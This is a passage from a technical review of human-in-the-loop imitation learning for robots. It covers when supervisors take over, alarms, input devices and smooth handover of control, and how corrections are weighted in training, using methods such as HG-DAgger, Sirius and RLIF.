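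Human gating did better in the test on a real robot, which had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that the experimenters had moved. TimelyDAgger came first, human gating second and plain demonstrations third at both of the board's new positions. Much of the expert's effort in the demonstrations went into picking up and passing the cable, which the policy could already do. When the expert took over late under human gating, they first had to realign the connector and try again, so some of the labels recorded recovery instead of a clean insertion.

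The results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method, so they are not strong evidence for the exact ranking of the methods. But they do count against reading the simulations as evidence that human takeovers are generally worse than demonstrations.

### Gaining time

The simplest remedy is to slow the robot down. In the worked example, the car travels 8.6 meters before its side reaches the line, whatever its speed. If the supervisor takes 1.74 seconds to start steering, the upper end of the range measured in the bend, and the correction is allowed another half second, the car would have to travel slower than about 3.8 m/s, or 14 km/h.

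Slowing down gives a supervisor more time to take over, but people also react more slowly when they have more time. By Mole and colleagues' formula, a supervisor who gains two seconds keeps only about 0.7 seconds as extra margin. Halving the speed from 5 to 2.5 m/s would move the average takeover slightly later in the drift, from 54% to 59% of the way to the edge. If the formula carries over, slower motion makes takeovers safer but does not make corrections start earlier in the drift.

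Corrections recorded at low speed may also not suit high speed, because a car handles differently at 30 m/s than at 5 m/s. This is less of a problem for a robot arm that will work slowly anyway.

Preparing the supervisor takes little effort. The meta-analysis suggests keeping phones out of reach and letting people practice a few takeovers before the real session starts. Supervisors who rest their hands on the controls also save the time of reaching for them.

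A display of what the robot detects or intends may also help people notice errors. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box revealed a missed hazard. These drivers were more aware of the situation than drivers with no display. A line showing the car's planned path did not clearly raise awareness, but it raised trust. The extra trust could be dangerous during a failure, because a driver who trusts the car more may wait longer to take over.

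#### Alarms

An alarm can help a supervisor notice a problem sooner, if it comes early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two cars whose warnings came on average 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the car left its lane. Almost none of the takeover times above are that short. In a handful of studies, a sound or a vibration cut takeover times by about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning.

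An alarm can also come too early. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may then treat it as a false alarm and not respond, which is dangerous once the hazard becomes real.

TimelyDAgger adjusts the alarm between these extremes after each takeover. It compares the expert's first movements with what the robot did just before and with what the policy would have done next. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the alarm probably came too late, so the method lowers the alarm threshold. If the expert does almost exactly what the policy would have done, the alarm probably came too early, so the method raises the threshold. This adjustment improved the trained policies on the two tasks where Zhao and colleagues tested it.

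A team that uses HG-DAgger without an alarm could run the same check on its recordings. If many corrections begin with a reversal, that would suggest the supervisor is stepping in late, which crash counts would not show.

#### Going back, or allowing for the delay

With some robots, the supervisor can partly make up for a late takeover by moving the robot back to where it was before the mistake and starting the correction there. This can work for an arm above a table but not for a car in traffic, and it can't restore an object the arm has already knocked over.

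Training can also take the delay into account. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* proposes a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), which asks the supervisor how late each takeover was. This can happen after the session, and the supervisor only has to choose one of four levels:

1. The learner had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious one, such as a mistake that would cause a crash within ten time steps.
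3. It was about to fail unless somebody acted at once.
4. It had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it.

LfDI then compares short stretches of the learner's driving. A stretch after which a supervisor took over was probably worse than one that an equally or more attentive supervisor let pass. From many such pairs, a network learns to score how bad each action is in each state. The policy learns to copy the supervisor where labels exist and to choose actions with low scores everywhere else, including the moments before a takeover, for which HG-DAgger has no labels.

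Human supervisors provided the corrections for three driving tasks in a simple simulator. "Ended early" covers crashes, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side:

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance driven | 509.5 | 927.7 |
| Highway | Ended early | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Ended early | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Completed | 52% | 51% |
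| Intersection | Ended early | 45% | 40% |

Knowing the delays accounts for only part of LfDI's large improvement on the highway. LfDI also learned from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which every crash counted as level 4. Without those runs, it drove 833 units and ended early 50% of the time, which is still far better than HG-DAgger. When the team replaced the answers about lateness with rough preset values, the distance fell to 706 units and 58% of runs ended early.

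The supervisors were also late partly by design. During the sessions, the experimenters gave them a target level of delay and raised it as the policy improved, to imitate people who gradually pay less attention. If supervisors stayed alert, LfDI would have less to repair, so its advantage over HG-DAgger would probably be smaller.

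## Input devices and a smooth change of control

A supervisor who reacts in time can still spoil the correction if their hand position doesn't match the robot's. Suppose a robot hand is holding a marker while the operator, who controls its fingers with a glove, rests an open hand on the table. If the operator takes over now, the robot copies the open hand and drops the marker. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump. It rarely happens when someone records a full demonstration, because they have control from the start and can match the robot's pose before the task begins. So a device that works well for demonstrations may work poorly for takeovers.

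The jump also damages the data. After the marker falls, the operator closes their hand to match the robot again, and the computer stores that movement as part of the correction. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* that the first recorded movements may then show the operator realigning their hand instead of fixing the policy's mistake. A policy trained on these movements could learn to open its fingers whenever it holds a marker.

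Kelly and colleagues' car was an easy case because the driver controlled only steering and speed. If the driver took over while the network was steering left and the driver's wheel pointed straight ahead, the front wheels would change angle suddenly, but the driver could quickly correct this. Mandlekar and colleagues note that driving tolerates such errors, since many different steering angles keep a car on the road. But a robot inserting a pod into a coffee machine hits the rim if it is slightly misaligned.

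### From hand movements to commands

With absolute commands, the robot goes to wherever the operator's hand is. If the gripper is 30 centimeters above the table and the operator's hand is at a height that corresponds to 50, the gripper jumps up by 20 centimeters at the takeover. With relative commands, the robot copies only the movement since the takeover:

$$x_{\text{robot}}(t) = x_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \bigl[x_{\text{hand}}(t) - x_{\text{hand}}(t_0)\bigr]$$

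Here $t_0$ is the moment of the takeover. The bracketed term is zero at $t_0$, so the gripper does not jump. If the operator then lowers their hand by 5 centimeters, the gripper goes from 30 to 25 centimeters. However, the hand and the robot stay misaligned, and the operator may run out of room to move. They then have to release control, bring their hand back and start again, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of the desk.

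Both of these are forms of position control, in which the position of the hand determines the position of the robot. A 3D mouse usually uses velocity control, in which the operator's input sets the robot's speed. The mouse is a small cap on a base that the operator pushes, pulls and twists, and the further they push it, the faster the gripper moves. The cap springs back to the center, so the operator has no pose to align. But if the robot is moving when the operator takes over, the robot stops abruptly unless they happen to push the cap the right way.

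A leader arm is a copy of the robot's arm, often smaller, that the operator moves by hand while the robot matches its joint positions. A passive leader arm stays where the operator left it while the policy moves the robot, so the two arms end up in different positions. Motors in the leader arm can prevent this by making it follow the robot until the operator takes over.

None of the comparison studies below covers all of the usual devices, so this table relies partly on how each device works:

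| Device | What it controls | Speed of takeover | Precision | Likely artifacts in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel and pedals | Steering and speed | Immediate | Enough to stay in a lane | A sudden change in steering angle |
| Smartphone | Position and rotation of one gripper | Fast: hold a button | Limited by a hand moving in free space | Pauses to reposition the phone |
| 3D mouse | Position and rotation of one gripper | Fast: push the cap | Good for slow or steady motion | Slow movements in separate segments |
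| VR controller | Position and rotation of one gripper per hand | Fast: press a button | Good for reaching, weaker for long rotations | Jerks, and pauses to recenter the hand |
| Passive leader arm | Every joint of the arm | Slow: match the robot first | Good for fine work | Realignment movements |
| Motorized leader arm | Every joint of the arm | Immediate | Good for fine work | Few, if it tracks the robot closely |
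| Glove | About 20 finger joints, but not the wrist | Depends on the software | Limited by differences between human and robot hands | Fingers that suddenly open or close |

In Mandlekar and colleagues' smartphone system, the operator watches the robot in a web browser, holds down a button to take over, and moves the phone to send relative commands in all six degrees of freedom. *RaC* (2025) likewise uses a VR controller. The gripper copies the controller's relative movements while the operator holds a side button, and the policy resumes when they release it.

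Some robots need more than one device. *Pixel* (2026) describes a mobile robot that operators control with leader arms for fine work at a table and with a VR system for whole-body tasks, where the operator has to walk around.

### What the comparison studies measured

Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026), in *Static Is Not Enough*, had 25 people control a robot arm with a VR controller and with a SpaceMouse, a common brand of 3D mouse. They did two static tasks, which allow slow, separate movements, and two dynamic ones, which require a single continuous motion. Each person had up to five attempts per task:

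| Task | Successful attempts, VR | Successful attempts, SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|
| First static task | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| Second static task | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 31.2% | 0% |
| Pulling paper from under a bottle | 50.9% | 33.3% |

Participants were faster with VR on all four tasks, but only the differences on the dynamic tasks were statistically significant. Flipping the object takes a sudden turn of the wrist, which the VR controller passes on to the robot but the SpaceMouse smooths into an even motion. Passing on sudden movements caused trouble in the paper task, where quick pulls with the VR controller often triggered the robot's speed limit.

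Every participant used VR first, for safety reasons. Practice should therefore have improved their results with the SpaceMouse, so VR's lead can't be due to practice, though it might be partly due to tiredness. A bigger limitation is that the study measured only how well people operated the robot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that VR gives better demonstrations, but they trained no policy and didn't record the robot's movements.

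In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (Aoki and Itadera, 2026), the better device depended on the movement. After a practice session, 23 people had three minutes to push as many buttons as they could, and then three minutes to turn as many knobs as they could by 180 degrees, using each device in a balanced order. They pushed more buttons with the VR controller but turned more knobs with the 3D mouse (in an analysis of 20 people). A half turn is too far for the wrist to move comfortably in one go, so they had to twist the VR controller in stages. With the 3D mouse, they could hold the cap to one side while the gripper kept turning.

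This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' study, in which some participants found rotation with the SpaceMouse unpredictable. But turning a knob is a steady rotation around one axis, while flipping an object is a quick movement that combines several axes. In addition, Aoki and Itadera measured only operator performance and workload.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AhaRobot*, measured both operator performance and the resulting policies, but in separate experiments with different devices. Their own device is a 26-faced handle with printed markers that an ordinary webcam tracks. It costs about $50, including foot pedals. People used the handle, a SpaceMouse and a leader arm for three fiddly tasks, such as putting a test tube in a rack, while watching through the robot's cameras. Successful attempts took an average of 45 seconds with the handle, 59 with the SpaceMouse and 65 with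 the leader arm. All attempts with the handle and the leader arm succeeded, but with the SpaceMouse only 44% of attempts to put a plate in a rack did.

The leader arm was an early prototype whose wrist often got stuck in awkward positions, so its slow times are weak evidence about better leader arms. In the second experiment, Cui and colleagues trained policies on demonstrations from the handle and from a VR system. Averaged over the stages of three tasks, the success rate was 73% with the handle and 70% with VR. The policies completed the full task in 18 and 17 of 30 trials, respectively, a difference too small to separate them. The VR system wasn't in the speed test, and the SpaceMouse and leader arm weren't in the policy test, so the results can't show whether a device that is faster to use also produces a better policy.

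Cui and colleagues found that an input device can make a policy fail. The operators drove the robot's wheeled base with pedals, and their small adjustments left spikes in the recorded speeds. When a policy was trained to predict those speeds, the base never started moving. When the policy predicted the distance from the starting point instead, the base moved smoothly.

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) links device and policy more directly. It compared VR, a SpaceMouse and kinesthetic teaching, in which a person grips the robot and moves it. Kinesthetic teaching gave the cleanest data and the best policies on three tabletop tasks, but it was too tiring for large-scale data collection. It would also suit takeovers in one respect, because a hand holding the robot can't be misaligned with it.

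None of these studies tested that, because no one in them had to interrupt a policy. The studies show which devices let people steer well once they have control.

### A leader arm that follows the robot

In RoboCopilot, Wu and colleagues' two-armed robot, motors keep the operator's controls aligned with the robot, much as a shaft keeps a car's steering wheel aligned with its front wheels. The controls are two leader arms, each a copy of the robot's arm at about 70% of its size, with a VR controller at the end as a handle. While the policy acts, the leader arms follow the robot, so they are already in the right pose when the operator engages them, which can be at any time.

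When the person has control, the leader and the robot's arm (the follower) pull on each other according to

$$\tau_F = K_p\,e + K_d\,\dot e$$

$$\tau_L = -\bigl(\alpha K_p\,e + \beta K_d\,\dot e\bigr)$$

Here $e$ is the angle of a leader joint minus the angle of the matching follower joint, and $\dot e$ is the rate at which this gap changes. $\tau_F$ and $\tau_L$ are the turning forces of the follower's and the leader's motors. $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how strongly the motors respond to the gap and to its rate of change. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the leader's motor applies $\alpha$ times the follower's turning force, in the opposite direction. For example, if both are 0.2 and a robot joint pushes against a table with 10 newton-meters, the operator feels 2 newton-meters.

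These settings depend on whether the policy or the operator is in control. During policy control, the leader's motors are stiff so that it stays close to the robot. After a takeover they become softer, which makes the leader less tiring to move. A leader arm that moves by itself is also safer than an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the operator's body, because a synchronized exoskeleton would pull the operator's arm along. The main drawback is cost, since the leader needs the same seven motors as the robot's arm, which cost about $1,200 per arm.

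Wu and colleagues' experiments show that corrections trained better policies than demonstrations did. They didn't compare their leader arm with other devices, so the experiments don't show whether the arm's motors contributed to this improvement.

Later systems vary this design. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a small tabletop leader that keeps receiving the robot's joint positions while the policy is in control. Its motors give force feedback for movement in three directions but not for rotation, which keeps the device light. In *I3L* (2026), the operator of one robot arm takes over by touching the leader. When the operator lets go, the software sets the leader's target to its current pose before the motors stiffen again, because an outdated target would make them jerk the leader out of place.

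### Rollback, alignment and blending

There is no leader arm for a hand with 20 joints that a person could simply take hold of. Zhu and colleagues faced this problem with a robot that has two such hands, each on an arm with seven joints. The operator wears gloves that send absolute commands, so a given finger posture always means the same thing in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own output. Relative commands would have avoided the jump but given up this consistency. Zhu and colleagues kept absolute commands and prepared each takeover in three steps:

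1. The computer stores the last 5 seconds of the robot's states, or 150 states at 30 per second. When the operator sees a failure coming, they choose a moment before the mistake and the robot moves back to its pose at that moment.
2. A screen shows the operator's pose beside the robot's, and the operator lines up their hands with it.
3. The operator takes over, and for 2 seconds the computer gradually replaces the robot's last finger command with the operator's.

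The third step is a linear blend. If $q^{\text{hold}}$ is the last command before the takeover, $q^{\text{teleop}}$ is the operator's live command and $s$ is the time since the takeover in seconds, the fingers receive

$$q^{\text{cmd}} = (1 - \alpha_s)\,q^{\text{hold}} + \alpha_s\,q^{\text{teleop}}, \qquad \alpha_s = \min(s/2,\; 1)$$

After 0.5 seconds, $\alpha_s$ is 0.25, so the command is 75% held and 25% the operator's. Suppose that a finger joint was at 60 degrees and the operator holds theirs at 20. The command is then

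$$0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 20 = 50 \text{ degrees}$$

With the blend, the joint reaches 40 degrees after one second and 20 degrees after two. The robot also has a speed limit of 10 degrees per time step, but this would give little protection on its own, because without the blend the joint could cover the same 40 degrees in four steps, or 0.13 seconds.

#### Which command to record

During the blend, the computer records the operator's live command as the label, although the robot receives the blended one. This makes sense because the blended command still contains the policy's old one. Half a second into a correction, three-quarters of a blended label would come from the finger posture the policy last commanded. The blended command also depends on how long ago the takeover happened, which the policy can't observe. A policy trained on blended labels might learn to change its grip slowly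 for no reason related to the task.

Recording the live command also has a drawback. For 2 seconds, the operator's actions only partly move the robot, a mild version of the problem Kelly and colleagues suspected in DAgger. If the marker starts to slip after half a second and the operator closes a finger by 10 degrees, the robot's finger closes by only 2.5 degrees. The operator might then squeeze too hard, and the computer would record that as the right response. Good alignment before the takeover keeps this problem small because the two commands are then almost the same.

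#### What rollback cannot undo

In one of Zhu and colleagues' five tasks, the hand rotates a marker between its fingers. They collected no corrections for this task because rollback restores the robot's pose but not the marker's.

The finished policies succeeded in every test, though two of them also needed reinforcement learning. The paper's ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, cover the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't show how much rollback, alignment and blending each contributed.

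### Relative commands for fingers

Li and colleagues solved the same problem with relative commands. In their system, HandITL, the robot's fingertips copy how far the operator's fingertips have moved since the takeover. An operator with an open hand can take over from a robot that is gripping a drill, and the grip doesn't change until the operator moves.

The HandITL paper compared its relative commands with an immediate switch to absolute commands. In each trial, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while the operator took over three times, for 30 takeovers per method and object. Immediate switching often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With the bread clip, HandITL reduced the average jump in the finger commands by 99.8%, but a large reduction is expected because a relative command starts from zero change by design. The more important question is whether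 people can still work well with relative commands after the takeover.

Li and colleagues tested that separately, with two operators who had control from the start. They picked up and placed small parts, and picked up a drill and pressed its trigger, in ten trials of each task per method:

| Finger commands | Time to place the parts | Failed grasps | Drill trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HandITL | 42.8 s | 1 | 8 of 10 |
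| Absolute | 52.9 s | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Relative, copying changes in joint angles | 56.7 s | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Relative, converting fingertip steps into joint steps | 68.0 s | 14 | 7 of 10 |

The two simpler kinds of relative command did worse than absolute ones. If the robot's thumb and finger are a centimeter further apart than the operator's at the takeover, they are still a centimeter apart when the operator's thumb and finger touch, and small objects fall through the gap. HandITL corrects for this by pulling the robot's fingertips together as the operator's fingertips move closer to each other. It still did worse than absolute commands on the drill's trigger, which takes an exact finger movement. Its lead in placing parts also came mostly from one operator, who was 16 seconds faster with it, while the other was 4 seconds faster.

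*EgoWild2Dex* (2026) combines relative commands with alignment. The robot's command stays frozen until the operator's arm and hand poses are close enough to it, and only the operator's movements after that change the command. This should leave a smaller offset, but the robot has to be able to wait while the operator aligns.

#### A partial switch

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses relative commands for the arm only. The operator holds a cube with printed markers, which a camera tracks, and presses a key to take over. The arm then copies the cube's movement since the key press. The fingers follow the operator's glove through absolute commands, and control passes to the person without a gradual blend. The fingers could therefore still jump, and Han and colleagues don't report how often they did.

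After three rounds of corrections, Han and colleagues' policy pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials and lifted a soft toy in 13. A policy trained on the same number of recordings, but without corrections, succeeded in 15 and 7. When training gave the corrections no extra weight, the results were 16 and 4, so the advantage depended heavily on the weighting.

Their corrections lasted about 3 seconds each. A 2-second blend like Zhu and colleagues' would take up about two-thirds of that time, so relative commands may work better for short corrections.

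#### Sharing control

HG-DAgger gives the operator full control during a correction, but HandITL also has a copilot mode in which the policy keeps acting and the operator adjusts its movements. In this mode, HandITL adds the operator's recent wrist movement to the policy's command for the arms. If the operator holds still, the adjustment fades and only the policy's command remains.

Li and colleagues trained policies on an extra hour of data, either from one of the modes or from ordinary demonstrations. Across three long tasks, the policies trained on corrections scored 19% higher on average than those trained on demonstrations, and copilot corrections generally did best. Smith and Sun (2026) found a larger effect in *BlenDAgger* when they blended the person's actions with the policy's throughout each correction. On two real tasks, the resulting policies scored at least 30 percentage points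 higher than those trained with HG-DAgger, and the transitions to human control were 57% smoother.

These results suggest that a person can give good labels without having sole control. Blended corrections may be easier to learn because they stay closer to what the policy already does. But if the policy is moving firmly in the wrong direction, the person has to work against it, and its error becomes part of the label. HandITL includes a full takeover mode for such cases.

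### Takeovers in the middle of an action chunk

Many recent policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and carry it out before they process new camera images. Zhu and colleagues' policy predicts 32 actions and executes 25 of them. At 30 actions per second, that takes

$$25 / 30 \approx 0.83 \text{ seconds}$$

If a takeover had to wait for the end of the chunk, the delay could be as long as the whole chunk and would average about 0.42 seconds. A gripper moving at 10 centimeters per second would travel up to 8 centimeters after the operator had reacted. To avoid this, the software has to check who is in control before it sends each action, and drop the rest of the chunk at a takeover. Rollback makes a delay less harmful to the data because the operator can go back to a point before the delay.

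On the robot arm in *I3L*, the human command replaces the policy's as soon as the operator touches the leader. When control returns to the policy, actions left over from an old chunk or predicted during the correction may no longer suit the robot's situation. The arm therefore holds still until the policy has made a new prediction.

*Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a way to resume without this pause. The policy receives the last few corrected actions as the fixed beginning of its next chunk and predicts how the movement should continue. The number of fixed actions depends on how long the prediction takes. If the prediction took a tenth of a second on a robot that executes 30 actions per second, three fixed actions would be enough.

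Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the operator finish the task instead of handing back control. This takes more time for the operator, who has to watch the policy before doing the rest of the task. Zhu and colleagues estimate 3.9 hours of work for 100 corrected runs, including resets, compared with 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations.

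## Which data to keep and how to train on them

A correction is only a small part of what the computer records during a run. Suppose a robot arm is making coffee. The learner picks up a pod and carries it to the machine without trouble in 20 seconds. Over the next 2 seconds, it lowers the pod at an angle, so the pod is about to hit the rim of its holder. The operator takes over, inserts the pod in 4 seconds and hands back control, and the learner closes the lid in another 6. At 20 commands per second, the recording contains 400 steps of the learner acting well, 40 of it acting badly, 80 of human correction and 120 of the learner acting well again.

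HG-DAgger trains on the 80 human steps and discards the other 560. *TRANSIC* (2024) describes several methods of learning from takeovers as different ways of weighting the steps in the same recording, with HG-DAgger giving the robot's own steps zero weight. The main alternatives appeared between 2020 and 2024. Their success rates are outdated, but the 2026 experiments described below build on their ideas.

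### Copying the learner's good behavior

Mandlekar and colleagues proposed Intervention Weighted Regression in 2020 because they expected HG-DAgger to change the policy too much between rounds. A policy retrained without its own earlier steps might, for example, approach a coffee machine from a new angle and make new mistakes that the existing corrections don't address. Their method therefore trains on the policy's own steps as well as the corrections. The previous policy already produces these actions, so copying them mainly discourages the new policy from changing where no change was needed.

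They also wanted the corrections to count for more than the rest of the data. In robot arm tasks, people tend to take over when the learner has trouble with a bottleneck, such as inserting the pod, and to hand back control once the robot is past it. The takeovers therefore show where the bottlenecks are, and the corrections show how to get through them.

A formula connects the two ideas. It treats the supervisor as someone who edits a dataset, choosing a distribution of runs $q$ that maximizes

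$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}[\log R(\tau)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)\bigr]$$

Here $\tau$ is one run of the task, $R(\tau)$ measures how well it went, and $p_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of runs that the current policy produces alone. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the dataset departs from what the policy does. A supervisor who takes over only where necessary improves the first term while increasing the divergence only slightly. Throwing away all the learner's steps increases the divergence. No supervisor calculates any of this, so the formula motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

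#### Weighting the two pools

Intervention Weighted Regression keeps human corrections in one pool and everything else in another, and draws half of each training batch from each. Suppose that there are 9,000 learner samples and 1,000 human ones. A batch of 200 then contains 100 from each pool, so any particular human sample has a 1 in 10 chance of being in it, and any particular learner sample a 1 in 90 chance. Each human sample counts nine times as much:

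$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_R|}{|\mathcal{D}_I|} = \frac{9{,}000}{1{,}000} = 9$$

where $\mathcal{D}_R$ is the robot's pool and $\mathcal{D}_I$ the pool of interventions. Without balancing, only 10% of the average batch would be human.

The weight adjusts automatically to the data, which saves tuning, but it can become too large. With 9,900 learner samples and 100 human samples, each human sample would count 99 times as much as a learner sample, so a single clumsy correction could have a large effect on the policy.

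#### Threading and coffee

Mandlekar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks: threading a rod through a ring, with one operator, and making coffee, with three. Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and did three rounds of corrections. For comparison, they also recorded more full demonstrations, with the same number of human steps:

| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
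| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Learner's steps kept, no balancing | 74.7% | not tested |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Part of the advantage might come from better data, since each method's policies led to different corrections. To check this, the team retrained on the recordings from the HG-DAgger sessions, this time including the learner's steps and using equal batches. Success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% on threading and from 69.6% to 85.6% on coffee, so the training method accounts for nearly all of the gain.

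The heavier weight on corrections can't by itself explain Intervention Weighted Regression's advantage over HG-DAgger. By the last round, each operator had recorded about as many correction steps as initial demonstration steps, so corrections already made up about half of HG-DAgger's training data. The other half was all demonstrations, whereas Intervention Weighted Regression also included the learner's own steps. But keeping those steps without giving corrections more weight didn't help on threading either, so the method seems to need both the learner's steps and the heavier weight.

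These policies were small networks that received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. The percentages are also slightly too high, because each is an average of the best result from each training run.

### Learning from what the supervisor lets pass

HG-DAgger ignores two clues about how well the learner is driving. If the supervisor lets the learner drive down the middle of a corridor, that driving is presumably acceptable, and if they take over near a wall, the driving just before was presumably bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues use both clues in a method they first presented in 2020 and describe in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021).

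Their learner has a cost function $Q(s,a)$, which gives a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and it always picks the action with the lowest cost. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three kinds of constraint:

1. **Good enough:** where the learner acted and nobody took over, the cost should be at most a threshold $B$.
2. **Bad:** for the learner's last steps before a takeover, the cost should be above $B$.
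3. **Correction:** where the human acted, the cost of the human's action should be lower than that of every other action.

Each broken constraint adds to the training error in proportion to how badly it is broken. With $B = 0$, an accepted step with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4, and a bad step with a cost of −0.3 adds 0.3. If the human's action costs −0.5 and one alternative costs −0.7, that pair adds 0.2. An action can satisfy the first constraint even if the human would have chosen differently, so the learner doesn't have to copy the human on accepted steps.

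Spencer and colleagues prove that a policy can imitate corrections almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers. For example, a car that keeps swerving towards the wall and then recovering exactly as the human did would have no training error under a method that learns only from corrections. HG-DAgger also trains on initial demonstrations of normal driving, which makes such an extreme result less likely.

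#### A minute of human driving

The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 preset maneuvers and had to learn a sharp right turn from scratch. The method marked the learner's last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which corresponds to the roughly 3 meters the car planned ahead.

The car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred human samples, which Spencer and colleagues put at about a minute of expert control. The full results are less one-sided than that suggests:

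| Method | Human samples until collision-free | Jerkiness of final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | over 1,680, never achieved | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger needed fewer human samples to stop hitting things, but its final policy weaved. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to training data made up mostly of abrupt recoveries. Their own method also used the learner's smoother driving that the human had accepted, which limited the weaving. Intervention Weighted Regression gets the same benefit, but their method does so without copying the learner's exact actions.

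A distracted supervisor may fail to take over when the robot drives badly, though, which labels the bad driving as good enough. In simulation, the method learned best when the supervisor was neither too quick nor too slow to take over, and an inconsistent supervisor limited how well the learner could do. The third constraint also compares the human's action with every alternative, which is easy with 64 maneuvers but impractical for a robot arm that can move in any direction at any speed.

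### Leaving out the last two seconds

Intervention Weighted Regression copies all the learner's steps, including the 40 in which the pod was heading for the rim. This trains the policy to repeat the mistake that the operator had to correct. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with Sirius, a system that improves a robot while it works under supervision. Sirius divides the data into demonstrations, corrections, the 15 learner steps before each takeover, and all other learner steps. The 15 steps last about 2 seconds, the average reaction time of the team's operator.

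Corrections receive half of the total training weight and the steps before a takeover receive none. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the remaining learner steps get what is left. The weight of a single step is the share that its class should have divided by the share that it does have. With invented numbers:

| Class | Steps | Share of data | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
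| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Other learner steps | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Just before a takeover | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Intervention Weighted Regression pools demonstrations with the learner's steps, so the demonstrations lose influence as the robot works longer. Sirius preserves their influence because the learner is at first much worse than the human demonstrator.

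Sirius trained better policies than Intervention Weighted Regression on two simulated and two real robot arm tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it improved on the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. Performance fell when they removed the special treatment of any one class of data. However, only one person supervised each task, and the real-robot results come from a single training run per method.

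The fixed window is a weak point. If a supervisor steps in 5 seconds after a mistake begins, Sirius discards the last 2 seconds of the mistake and trains on the first 3. If the supervisor reacts in half a second, Sirius discards some good behavior too, which does less harm because good behavior is usually plentiful in the data.

#### Other uses for the discarded steps

The steps before a takeover can still teach a robot to recognize when it needs help. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) trained a gate to recognize when a separate corrective controller should adjust the policy's movements. A gate trained on the states just before takeovers switched on in all ten runs without a human. One trained on states from within the corrections switched on in none of its ten, probably because corrections mostly show the robot already recovering.

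The second version switched on in every run, but that doesn't prove it did so at the right times. In held-out data from a marker insertion task, it detected 17 of 36 takeovers. That is useful for a controller that makes small adjustments, but it would be a poor replacement for a human supervisor.

### From copying to reinforcement learning

All these methods rely on the human's actions being worth copying, but corrections are often worse than the same person's demonstrations. A policy that copies a driver's emergency braking, for example, learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier.

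Reinforcement learning can find actions that nobody demonstrated. It usually learns a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of all the reward that will follow an action, and updates it according to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the policy would take there, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Good and bad outcomes thus affect the values of the actions that led to them.

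#### A takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the takeover itself as the reward signal. The learner's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The method keeps all the data, and the policy learns to avoid situations in which someone would step in. The update also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead to a takeover. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, such an action ten steps earlier has a value of about −0.6. Unlike Sirius, RLIF doesn't need to divide steps sharply into good and bad.

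In the simulated tests, a program played the supervisor. Its judgment of when to take over was good, but its own skill varied. The scores below use a scale on which a reference expert gets 100:

| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
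| Walking on two legs | about 110 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |

With a supervisor that could barely walk, RLIF produced a policy that walked as well as the expert. The useful information was in when the supervisor chose to take over, since random takeovers by the same supervisor were nearly useless (last column). On a real robot supervised by a person, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, and it succeeded every time.

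RLIF therefore needs someone who reliably recognizes bad behavior, even if they can't correct it well. People may not fully meet this condition, since participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study reacted more to stalled progress than to bad actions. That habit at least discourages the robot from standing still, which earns no penalty unless the supervisor takes over.

#### Corrections in a replay buffer

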